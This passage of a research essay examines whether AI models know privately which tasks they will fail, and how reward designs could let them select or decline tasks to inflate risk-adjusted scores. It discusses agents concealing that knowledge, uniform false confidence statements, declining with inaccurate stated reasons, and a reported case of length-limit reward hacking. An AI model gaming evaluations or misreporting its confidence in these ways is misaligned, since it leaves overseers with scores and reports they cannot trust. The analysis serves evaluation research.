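$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + cS$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ correct the risk model's predictions if they are too optimistic or too extreme. If $c$ is clearly different from zero, the signal contains private knowledge relative to that risk model. The developer should then check that the signal also improves predictions on new tasks. This check matters most for readings of internal activations, because with thousands of numbers to choose from, some will match past results by chance.

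### How many tasks

The number of tasks depends on how small an advantage the developer wants to detect. Suppose the risk model gives every task the same chance of success, $p$, and the signal divides the tasks into equal halves. The model's success rate is $p+s$ on the half it labels easy and $p-s$ on the other half. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the developer needs about

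$$N \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p(1-p) - s^2}{s^2}$$

The table applies this formula to tasks with a predicted success rate of 60%.

| Success on tasks labelled easy | Success on tasks labelled hard | Gain from attempting only "easy" tasks | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 20 points | About 40 |
| 70% | 50% | 10 points | About 180 |
| 65% | 55% | 5 points | About 750 |
| 62.5% | 57.5% | 2.5 points | About 3,000 |

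If the agent's advantage over the risk model is half as large, detecting it takes roughly four times as many tasks. Ten attempts at one task give a better estimate of how hard that task is for the model, but they don't count as ten tasks.

ExpertTest needs more tasks because a pair is informative only if its two tasks differ in both signal and outcome. In the 70%-and-50% example, only a quarter of randomly matched pairs would differ in both, so the test would need about 370 tasks instead of 180. In the emergency-room study, just 70 of the 1,808 pairs did, partly because doctors admitted most patients. An AI model that accepts nearly every task would also produce few informative pairs.

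The test also needs more cases when the outcome is rare. In the surgical study, only 188 of nearly 18,000 patients died. Boeck and colleagues expected a quarter of their patients to die, and calculated that they needed 450 patients for a 90% chance of telling a discrimination of 0.6 from 0.5. The signal in the 70%-and-50% example has a discrimination of about 0.6.

### Missing outcomes

When an agent declines a case, the evaluator usually doesn't learn how the agent would have done on it. In the earlier example with 100 tasks, the agent's 80% success rate on the 50 it accepted could reflect skill or selection. If it then attempts the other 50 and succeeds at only 40%, selection is the likely explanation. A developer that can't run all the declined tasks could run ten chosen at random and count each result five times.

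Hospitals can't do this with patients. Wong and colleagues' data included only people who had an operation, so it left out anyone a surgeon had already refused as too frail. If surgeons had used their private knowledge to turn people away, the study would have missed that part of their knowledge.

Finkelstein and Poterba describe a similar gap in research on life insurance. People who know they are likely to die soon may buy a policy and then die before a survey can include them. An early study that included existing policyholders found no link between life insurance and death rates, but a later study of new buyers found one.

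If the agent has to attempt every task, it may put less effort into those it would have declined, making them look harder than they are. Using separate copies of an AI model to forecast and do the work prevents the forecast from influencing the work, but each copy might still recognize the tasks it would decline.

Private knowledge is also hard to identify when the agent's decision is meant to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) applied ExpertTest to college advisers at Georgia State University. The advisers chose from 20 kinds of help, such as suggesting that a student see an instructor or seek career counselling. For five of these, who received the help had a statistically significant link to how students later did, after allowing for the data available to an algorithm. If none of the 20 had a real link, about one would still reach significance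 by chance for each outcome tested.

The advisers' notes mention students' money troubles and personal circumstances, which supports the view that they used information an algorithm didn't have. But good advice can also improve a student's results, so advice and results could be linked even if advisers chose whom to help without any special knowledge. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of advice and results alone aren't enough to tell whether advisers used such information.

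### Agents that hide what they know

An agent that profits from private knowledge may not want to reveal it. The regression would still detect this knowledge if the agent lied consistently, because calling every easy task hard and every hard task easy would make $c$ negative. ExpertTest checks for predictions that fit unusually well, so to catch this lying the evaluator would also have to check for predictions that fit unusually badly. An agent could defeat both tests by answering "60%" for every task.

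For this reason, a null result on stated confidence doesn't rule out private knowledge. The agent might still accept only the easy cases, like the surgeon who quoted 10% for every patient.

What people say can also reveal private knowledge that their choices do not. Hendren cites an earlier study of long-term care insurance in which people's stated expectations predicted who would enter a nursing home, but their decisions to buy insurance did not. The evaluator therefore needs to test both statements and choices.

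An agent's choices reveal its private knowledge only if it has a reason to act on that knowledge. An agent that accepts every task to earn a fee may start turning down the hard ones if the developer cuts the fee, so the developer should test it under the incentives it will face in use.

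## Whether AI models predict their own success better than outsiders do

Few researchers have tested whether an AI model's own view improves the best outside prediction of its success. Most have made a simpler comparison between forecasts that use the model itself (by asking it, training it or reading its internal activations) and forecasts from an *outside predictor* built on a different model.

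On short exam questions, AI models and outsiders usually predict the models' success about equally well. That is encouraging for a developer who wants to build a risk model, but it doesn't settle whether the agent has private knowledge of case difficulty.

### Models predicting each other's exam results

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from abstract algebra to international law. Two open models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, answered the questions. Xiao and colleagues then trained each model on about 10,000 results to predict, from the question alone, whether a given model would answer it correctly. They tested the predictions on about 3,500 other questions.

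Llama was right about its own success 77.6% of the time, and Qwen was right about Llama's 78.2% of the time. We can learn very little from these figures, because Llama answered 78.3% of the exam correctly, so a predictor that always predicted success would have scored about as well. Discrimination, or how well a predictor ranks successes above failures, is more informative here.

| Predictor | Discrimination on Llama's results | Discrimination on Qwen's results |
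|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.747 | 0.732 |
| Qwen | 0.753 | 0.763 |

Both models clearly learned something about which questions are hard. Qwen was the better predictor in both columns, so its lead in predicting itself may have little to do with self-knowledge. Averaging across the two models allows for this difference in skill. The self-predictions average 0.755 and the predictions about the other model average 0.743, so self-prediction has an advantage of about 0.01, which could easily be noise. The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models gives 0.01 or less.

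When the predictors also had Llama's answer, Qwen judged it much better than Llama did, with a discrimination of 0.875 against 0.788. Qwen has more knowledge of the material, so it can detect more of Llama's mistakes. This matters for checking finished work, but an agent selecting tasks usually has to choose before it has an answer.

The predictions also improved when the predictor learned from more models' results. A small model predicting from the question reached a discrimination of 0.735 when trained on the results of Llama-3.1-8B alone, and 0.781 when trained on the results of eight models. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a developer can learn about one agent's weaknesses from other agents' results.

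*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports a similar pattern without any training. In the study, 20 models each predicted whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. The study then compared two forecasts of a typical model's success on each benchmark. One was the model's own confidence, sampled 20 times, and the other was the average of one yes-or-no judgement from every model. The group average was the better forecast on every benchmark but one, where the two were nearly equal.

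### How agreement between models can hide private knowledge

Two predictors can be equally accurate and still rely on different information. Suppose models A and B each get 500 of 1,000 questions right. Both are right on 400 and both are wrong on 400, so their results match on 80% of the questions.

An outside predictor with perfect information about which questions B will get right, but no information specific to A, would predict A's results correctly on 800 questions. A predictor based on A itself that is right 80% of the time on every kind of question would also be correct on 800, so the two would tie.

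Yet A could use its own predictor to choose which questions to attempt. The outside predictor predicts success on 500 questions, and A will succeed on 400 of these, or 80%. A's own predictor predicts success on 320 of those 400 questions and on only 20 of the 100 that A will fail. If A attempts just these 340 questions, it will succeed on 94% of them. An evaluator that used the outside predictor as its risk model would expect 80%, so A would gain 14 percentage points by selecting questions.

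The predictors differ on the 200 questions where A and B have opposite results. The outside predictor is always wrong about A on these questions, while A's own predictor is right 80% of the time.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a model's success can be predicted from its own internal state and from another model's. The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. As a model reads a question, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Ashuach and colleagues recorded these at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything, and trained simple predictors on them. For example, one predictor could forecast Llama's success from Llama's activations, and another from Gemma's.

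Across all the questions, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its success better than outside sources did. Gemma's activations were slightly better than the alternatives at predicting Gemma's success on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success. Gemma's activations may contain more information about questions in general.

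Pairs of models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at the cases where the models disagreed, a model's own activations predicted its success better than the best outside source did, for all three models on all three factual datasets. They put the advantage at about 5% of the gap between the outside predictor's score and a perfect score.

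The advantage in discrimination was small. It ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 for the three original models in a version of the analysis that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as another outside source. The best case was Gemma on trivia questions, with a score of about 0.53 against 0.50, which is equivalent to guessing. Qwen-3-32B had a clear advantage on two of the three factual datasets.

In maths, models' own activations were no better than outside activations at predicting their success, even on problems where the models disagreed. On one set of school-level word problems, outside activations often did better, although each pair of models disagreed on fewer than 220 of these problems.

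Memory plausibly explains the difference between subjects. Whether a model can name a film's director depends on what it retained from training, which varies between models. The difficulty of a maths problem lies more in the problem itself, which any model can read. Two further results fit this explanation. The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early stages of a model's processing and grew in the later ones, where earlier research suggests that models retrieve facts. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, predictors kept 54% to 75% of their power on the factual datasets. Much of the signal therefore seems to be how familiar the model is with the question's topic.

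These results are evidence that models have some private knowledge of their factual recall, relative to a predictor built on another model of similar size. They don't show how much an agent could gain from that knowledge, because an agent doesn't know in advance which questions it will disagree with another model on, and so can't restrict itself to them. The comparison also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. If B's activations reveal B's own chances of success, they will favor the wrong prediction for A whenever A and B have opposite results, even if A's activations contain no special information about A.

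Both Ashuach and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues compared the predictors without combining them. Combining the two predictors across all the questions would give a better answer. Wong and colleagues did this kind of analysis for surgery, combining surgical teams' estimates with a risk formula.

### Predicting ability and predicting conduct

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked the broader question of whether a model's description of how it will behave is specific to that model. They ran nine evaluations on nine models from six developers, testing three of the models both with and without extended reasoning. Most of the evaluations concern conduct, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, lies under pressure or exploits a flaw in a scoring rule. In the only one that concerns capability, the model has to predict how its exam results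 will vary by subject.

The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual rates.

| Basis of the prediction | Capability | Average of all nine evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, from a description of the test | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| The model's forecast about itself, after seeing the questions | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.40 | 0.28 |
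| Other models' forecasts about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual results | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Asking a model whether it would succeed predicted its success no better than asking it whether AI agents in general would. Other models' actual results, which a developer can look up without consulting the agent, were far more useful than any model's prediction.

The capability column leaves open whether models have private knowledge of what they can do. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in that evaluation was specific to a particular model. The same subjects were hard for all the models, so even perfect self-knowledge would have added almost nothing. The test also used averages for whole subjects, and a model with no unusual weakness in algebra might still be able to predict which algebra questions it would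 get wrong.

Blandfort and Pawar also gave each model a record of its own results under some conditions and asked it to predict its results under the others. They gave the same record to an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4. The analyst's predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the results, compared with 0.19 for the models' predictions about themselves. On capability, the correlations were 0.19 for the analyst and 0.10 for the models. Any self-knowledge the models had did not make up for their being worse at interpreting the record.

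This study included a version of the combined test. When other models' actual results were already taken into account, a model's forecast from a description of the evaluation did not detectably improve the prediction. Its forecast after seeing the questions improved it a little (remaining correlation 0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.20), mostly in the evaluations of demographic bias and of whether models give in to objections. The improvement might come from self-knowledge or from information in the questions that the other models' average did not capture. Either would count as private knowledge if the evaluator's risk model used only that average.

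Other research on whether models can predict their own behaviour, as opposed to their success, is divided. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage. After Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on data about their own behaviour and each other's, neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

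Similarity between models may explain part of the disagreement. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour outperformed other models trained to predict that behaviour. It also describes a later argument that models predict any similar model well, and that each model is most similar to itself. If this is right, the extent of an agent's private knowledge depends on which outside predictor the developer uses. An older version of the agent would be a better predictor than an unrelated model, and a copy might be better still.

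### Hard for people and hard for the model

A developer might hope to avoid these comparisons by using human ratings of difficulty. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a problem's difficulty for humans matches its difficulty for models. They used problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, which have difficulty scores based on students' results, and had models attempt each one repeatedly. They then trained predictors on activations recorded before the models began to answer.

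The activations correlated much more strongly with a problem's difficulty for humans than with the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83–0.87 and 0.40–0.64 respectively. Part of this gap may come from measurement. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated the success rate of GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model in the study, from only five attempts at each problem. Success rates also hardly vary when a model solves nearly every problem, which leaves little to predict.

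Human difficulty scores forecast a model's failures less well than predictors trained on that model's successes did. As GPT-OSS-20B spent more effort on reasoning, the correlation between its predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. It also wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that people find hard, including problems that it solved reliably. A developer who adjusted for difficulty with human ratings would therefore overestimate how hard some tasks are for the model and underestimate others. An agent that could tell which were which could use that knowledge to choose its tasks.

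These results don't establish that the agent can predict its own success better than an outsider can. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the activations only with simple outside predictors, such as one that used the words in the problem. The activations usually predicted success better. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, the rank correlation with its success rate was 0.64 for activations and 0.47 for words. But on coding tasks, the predictor based on words did slightly better for one model. Another model reading the same problem would be a much stronger outside predictor, and Ashuach and colleagues found that such a predictor does as well in maths as the model's own activations. The activations may therefore contain information about the problem that another model could also get by reading it.

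*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives a similar warning about models' self-reports. In the tests it examined, a simple predictor did as well as the model's own reports, even though it used only the numerical form in which the text enters the model.

### Missing knowledge or poor self-report

One reading of this evidence is that models have almost no private knowledge of their chances of success. They learn which tasks are hard in general, which any other model with the same information can also learn. The near-ties in Xiao and colleagues' experiment and the maths results support this reading.

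Models may instead have such knowledge but not express it when asked. The factual results suggest this, since the predictors there used activations, not statements. In a related study, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) had models predict facts about people and other cases from tables of data, across 31 datasets. A model's rating of how well it would do was a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance. The spread of its predictions was much more informative, partly because a model that gives nearly the same answer for every case is often guessing. However, a developer can calculate that spread from the predictions without asking the model, so this information need not stay private.

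Models can predict better than chance which exam questions they will find hard. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked models to sort questions by how hard they would find them. Small models put about 60% of pairs in the right order and larger ones about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The study didn't compare these predictions with an outsider's, so the scores could reflect general knowledge of what makes a question hard.

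If models fail to express what they know, training might teach them to do so. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step of a task its chance of eventual success. The tasks involved simulated households, text games and an online shop. The reward was highest, on average, when the stated chance matched the true one. Discrimination rose from 0.46–0.58 before training to 0.68–0.85 afterwards.

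Some of that gain came from using the length of an attempt as a cue, since long attempts usually fail. After Hathidara removed the effects of step number and output length, discrimination was still 0.63–0.81, compared with roughly 0.5 for the untrained model. In a further experiment with a live agent, the trained model could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, which is what an agent needs to know for selection. It was less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

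Training also showed the model which attempts had succeeded, so it may have learned which kinds of task it fails, as an outsider could, instead of learning to report something it already knew. Training a different model on the same record of successes and failures would help distinguish these explanations, but Hathidara compared the agent only with untrained and differently trained versions of itself and with simple statistical baselines.

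Before training, the model's uncertainty about which word to write next predicted its success better than its stated confidence did in all three settings. This suggests that the model already had some information about its chances of success that its stated confidence left out, but it doesn't show that an outsider would have missed that information.

Both readings could be right for different kinds of task. For exam questions and maths, there is little sign that a model can predict its own success better than a good outsider can. For factual recall, its activations contain a little extra information about its chances. An agent might use this information to choose tasks even if it couldn't state it, but none of the comparisons with outsiders described here let the models choose tasks for a score. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) did let models choose contracts,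 but it focused on how well they used their own forecasts.

### Long tasks and the strongest models

Most comparisons between a model's predictions of its own success and an outsider's involve short questions and models far weaker than the best now available. Blandfort and Pawar included stronger models, among them Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, but their capability test covered only average results by subject.

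In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 longer software tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. Before a model started, a second copy of it read the task and the existing code, without running anything, and estimated the chance of success.

| Model | Tasks solved | Discrimination before starting |
|---|---|---|
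| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and Gemini's estimates of its chance of success averaged 99%. Overconfidence alone wouldn't prevent selection, but the models also ranked the tasks poorly. With 100 tasks, the ranking scores were imprecise. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex ran from 0.50, the score expected from guessing, to 0.75.

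Kaddour and colleagues had models judge their own and each other's finished work on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex had a discrimination of 0.55 on its own solutions and 0.39 on Gemini's. Gemini scored 0.57 on its own and 0.55 on GPT-5.2-Codex's. These numbers are too rough to show whether a model judges its own work better or worse than an outsider does, and judgements of finished work usually come too late to help select tasks.

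Two other studies of agents have a similar limitation. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, found that small models' activations during multi-step coding tasks predicted success better than measures taken from their text output. They read the activations while the work was under way, and did not test whether another model's activations could predict success. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared agents' stated confidence with a forecast based on a record of earlier attempts. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, the forecast had an average discrimination of 0.86, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence. This is good evidence that an outsider with a record of earlier attempts can predict success better than an agent's self-report does, but both predictions were made after the agent had finished.

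The missing experiment would run the combined test on one of the strongest models, using a large set of long tasks and an outside predictor trained on that model's past results.

Results on short questions are a poor guide to long tasks. Outsiders predict exam results well largely because models fail the same questions. Models might differ more on long tasks, where success depends on how each one plans, uses tools and recovers from mistakes. In Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies over a long interaction, about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, against 4% for exam results. If success on long tasks varies in the same way, a risk model based on other models' results will be weak, leaving more room for an agent to have private knowledge. The agent may still have none. In the same evaluations, the models' forecasts of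 their own behavior had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.22 with what they did.

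## How an AI system can select its cases

An AI model that can foresee its failures benefits from this only if it can influence which tasks count towards its score. In the simplest outcome-based training, it can't, because the developer chooses the task and the model scores zero whether it fails, gives up or says it doesn't know. Models have more room to select when developers let them decline tasks, pick work from a list or decide when a job is finished.

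### Five ways to avoid a hard task

In the examples below, models had an opportunity to select, but nobody showed that they used private knowledge to raise a score.

The most direct way for an AI system to select its cases is to decline some of them. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a model that searches Wikipedia for answers and can reply that it doesn't have enough information. Declining helps the model in training only if the developer scores it differently from a wrong answer. Once deployed, a model can decline whenever its users tolerate it.

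A model can also choose from a queue. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude that wrote a large program together. Each copy claimed its own tasks, usually taking the "next most obvious" problem. If Carlini had scored each copy on its success rate, each would have had a reason to leave the hardest bugs to the others. Models mainly choose from queues in deployment, because developers usually assign the tasks in training. Models do have preferences when they get a choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then carried them out, and they leaned more towards short tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing lists.

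When a request is unclear, a model can answer an easier version of it. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a system built on Google's Gemini on 700 problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of its 212 candidate solutions, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the problem as intended. The other 50 may have been honest misreadings. Answering an easier version can happen in training as well as in deployment, and it benefits the model whenever the checker accepts that version. Sometimes the model could have solved the harder version too. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI system settled one version of a vaguely worded problem, and then the intended version after a user asked for it.

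On long tasks, models choose many of their own subgoals, in both training and deployment. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which players decide which potions to learn to make. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose two-ingredient potions over four-ingredient ones more often than people did. Easy subgoals raise a model's score only if the evaluator gives credit for them. A reward for the final result alone gives no credit for easy steps that don't contribute to that result.

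Finally, a model can stop early. In deployment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks prematurely as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. Developers can also train a model to stop. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proposes a fixed reward for a model that breaks off its reasoning and hands the question over. Stopping early could be especially useful for selection, because the model has already learned something about the task by working on it.

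### What the reward teaches

Suppose a developer adjusts rewards for difficulty and lets the model decline. An attempt earns the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the predicted success rate $p$. Declining earns zero. If the model's true chance of success is $q$, given everything it can tell about the task, an attempt earns on average

$$q - p$$

The best policy is therefore to attempt a task only when $q$ is greater than $p$. Under this policy, the model declines a task with a 90% chance of success if the developer predicted 95%, and attempts one with a 10% chance if the developer predicted 5%. This is residual selection, which the reward directly encourages.

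Most reinforcement learning also subtracts an expected reward, known as a *baseline*, but it does so whatever the model does. If the model attempts the task with probability $a$ and the baseline is $b$, its average reward is

$$a(q-b) + (1-a)(0-b) = aq - b$$

The baseline lowers the total by the same amount for every value of $a$, so it doesn't change which value is best. The model should attempt any task it has some chance of solving. The table compares the two methods on tasks with a predicted success rate of 60%.

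| Average reward | Attempt a task with an 80% chance | Attempt a task with a 40% chance | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Baseline of 0.6 subtracted from every action | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.6 subtracted from attempts only | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

With the baseline, attempting the harder task earns −0.2, which is better than the −0.6 for declining. With the adjusted reward, declining is better.

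Developers use baselines to make learning steadier, by giving little credit for an ordinary success on an easy task. The baseline doesn't favour any action on average. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so any update that makes one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total, and the baseline's contributions cancel out.

The group average in GRPO works as a baseline if the developer counts declined attempts as zeros in the average and also subtracts the average from them. If the developer instead leaves declined attempts out of the average and gives them no credit or blame, the adjustment applies only to real attempts. A developer could make that change for good reasons without realizing that it lets the model decline without penalty.

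### Selecting without being able to explain it

A model can learn this kind of selection without forecasting its success or being able to describe what makes a task hard. Suppose the tasks with a 40% chance of success all involve an unfamiliar software library, and the model starts by declining one task in ten at random. Attempting the library tasks earns less than declining them, so each update makes the model slightly less likely to attempt a task when the internal activations that go with that library are present. After enough updates, it declines most tasks that involve the library and attempts the other tasks.

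This process doesn't reward the model for explaining its choices accurately. If a user asks why it declined a task, it might answer that the instructions were vague. It might also still give a 60% chance of success for every task. Similarly, a surgeon who refers a patient to a colleague because of a feeling of unease may not give an accurate reason for the referral. The updates can reinforce declining only if the model sometimes declines during training.

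### Unfinished answers that don't count

Something similar to the free way out appeared in the training of a maths model. Training runs usually cap answer length, and an answer that hits the cap gets no reward even if the reasoning was going well. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared three ways of treating these unfinished answers in a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Treatment of unfinished answers | What happened in training |
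|---|---|
| Count them as failures | Overall accuracy rose |
| Leave them out of the group average and give them no credit or blame | Accuracy on finished answers rose, but more answers ran over the limit and overall accuracy fell |
| Count them as failures in the average, but give them no credit or blame | Overall accuracy rose |

One treatment left out unfinished answers entirely, so a model could avoid losing credit for a wrong answer by running over the length limit. The developers called the result "a form of reward hacking". When they later allowed answers four times as long, the model trained under this treatment was no more accurate than the other two.

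Counting unfinished answers in the average was enough to prevent the problem. Suppose 60% of answers finish and half of those are correct. The average over all answers is then 30%. A finished answer scores 20 points above that on average, while an unfinished one gets zero, so the model gains by finishing.

This is the closest published example of selection emerging from training, but it isn't clear that the model was avoiding particular problems. It may just have written longer answers to everything. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that leaving more of the cut-off answers unscored made a coding model's answers lengthen faster towards the limit, which fits that explanation.

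No published study appears to have shown residual selection emerging from training. To test for it, researchers would have to train an AI system that is rewarded relative to a risk model's predictions and can decline tasks without penalty. They would then check whether the system learned to decline tasks that were harder than predicted.

### Training models to decline

There is better evidence that training can teach models to select cases by difficulty in general. Developers often want this, because a model that declines is less likely to invent an answer. A common scoring scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the best policy under this scheme is to decline whenever the chance of success is below 50%, however hard the questions are.

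Zhang and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for declining. Their 7-billion-parameter model had first learned from 5,000 worked examples of searching. The results below are averages over three sets of questions.

| Reward for declining | Questions declined | Correct, as a share of all questions | Correct, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
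| 0 | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| 0.2 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| 0.4 | 33.8% | 46.9% | 70.8% |
| 0.6 | 42.1% | 43.8% | 75.0% |

Raising the reward for declining from 0 to 0.2 led the model to decline about another 23% of the questions, while its correct answers fell by only 6.4 percentage points. If its skill was otherwise unchanged, it would have got roughly 28% of those extra questions right, compared with 65% of the ones it still answered. Nobody had labelled the hard questions for it. But the reward for declining was the same for every question, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could judge difficulty better than a risk model. An outsider might have recognized the same questions as hard. The model could also decline after its searches had turned up nothing, which makes failure much easier to foresee.

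Training doesn't reliably find the best policy, though. Without training on the worked examples, the model declined 99.9% of questions when declining earned a reward of just 0.05. With no reward for declining, the same model learned to answer 49.3% correctly, so declining earned it about 0.05 per question instead of about 0.49. A model that rarely succeeds at first can earn more by declining. It may never recover, *KARL* (2026) explains, because learning stops once every attempt in a group is a refusal and all the rewards are equal. So a model that declines nearly everything can't necessarily tell hard tasks from easy ones.

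To avoid this collapse, Zhang and colleagues made the reward for declining depend on the model's earlier success rate on each question, $p$. In the simplest version, the reward is $1-p$, which is highest on questions that look hard. Risk adjustment instead rewards declining most on tasks that look easy, because subtracting $p$ from the reward for an attempt has the same effect as leaving that reward unchanged and giving $p$ for declining. On a question with a predicted success rate of 80%, Zhang and colleagues' model should decline if its true chance of success is below 20%, whereas a model with a risk-adjusted reward should decline if it is below 80%. A small amount of private knowledge would therefore change only the risk-adjusted model's decision on this question.

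### Nine contracts

The most detailed study of models choosing their own tasks, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, involved no training. Barkan, Black and Sourbut first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate, as a percentage, their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. They switched off extended reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before giving an estimate. All the models were overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the two apart. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

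Barkan and colleagues then offered the models a series of nine contracts, each for one coding task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code passed the tests and lost $1 if it didn't, while a model that declined earned nothing. Each model could see its earlier decisions, code and results. Each went through 512 of these series and could solve half of the tasks.

These payments have the same form as the accept-or-decline reward, because the dollar won or lost is twice the difference between the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and the 50% success rate. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even on average. A model with perfect foresight would make 50 cents per contract offered.

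Some models did much better after a few failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. Profits also rose sharply for the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, although their ability to tell the tasks apart improved only slightly.

A model can earn more in this way without getting any better at ranking tasks. Suppose it succeeds on 70% of the half of contracts it is more confident about and 30% of the rest. If it accepts them all, it breaks even. If it accepts only the first half, it makes an average of 40 cents on each of those, or 20 cents per contract offered. The model could already tell which contracts were more promising, but overconfidence led it to accept the others too.

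Nearly all of the models' decisions fitted a rule of accepting a contract when their stated confidence was above some cutoff. For these models at least, asking for a probability therefore revealed much of what guided their choices. The models were also cautious about losses, so a small drop in confidence could greatly reduce the number of contracts they accepted.

The change in behaviour is probably due in part to the instructions, which told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The study shows that some models can profit from following this advice, but not that they would start selecting cases without it.

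The experiment by Barkan and colleagues also provides no evidence about private knowledge. To make the contracts comparable, they used only tasks that every model in the original group had solved or that every one had failed. An evaluator with another model's results could have predicted the outcomes almost perfectly, and if payments had been risk-adjusted using those results, the models would have gained nothing by being selective.

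In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chance of success after every step (up to 70 per task). Using these estimates to abandon failing tasks would require them to improve as the work went on, but only four models were clearly better at telling success from failure at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models ranked tasks better in the early steps and then got worse, because they slowly became more confident about tasks they were going to fail. They would have selected best by deciding early in the work which tasks to abandon. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old.

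### Simulated job markets

Researchers have also built simulated markets in which AI agents compete for work. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) models such a market mathematically. Agents in the model accept or reject contracts. One assumption is that an agent generally knows its own abilities better than its reputation reveals, because it can test itself in private.

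Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated similar ideas in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. When the prompt told agents to assess their own competitiveness, their average market share rose from 10.2% to 14.8%. Linking pay to quality instead of paying a flat fee roughly doubled the benefit to clients. But in the main experiments, a formula generated the quality of the work from the agent's skill at that type of job, so an agent could learn which type suited it, but no individual job was easier than it looked.

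*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) created a market in which 25 agents posted, bid for and did real tasks of 234 kinds, including data analysis and document editing. A task's value to the agent that posted it was five times the task's normal computing cost, divided by its success rate. A task that normally cost $1 was therefore worth $5 if it always succeeded and $10 if it succeeded half the time. This formula adjusts for recorded difficulty but not hidden difficulty.

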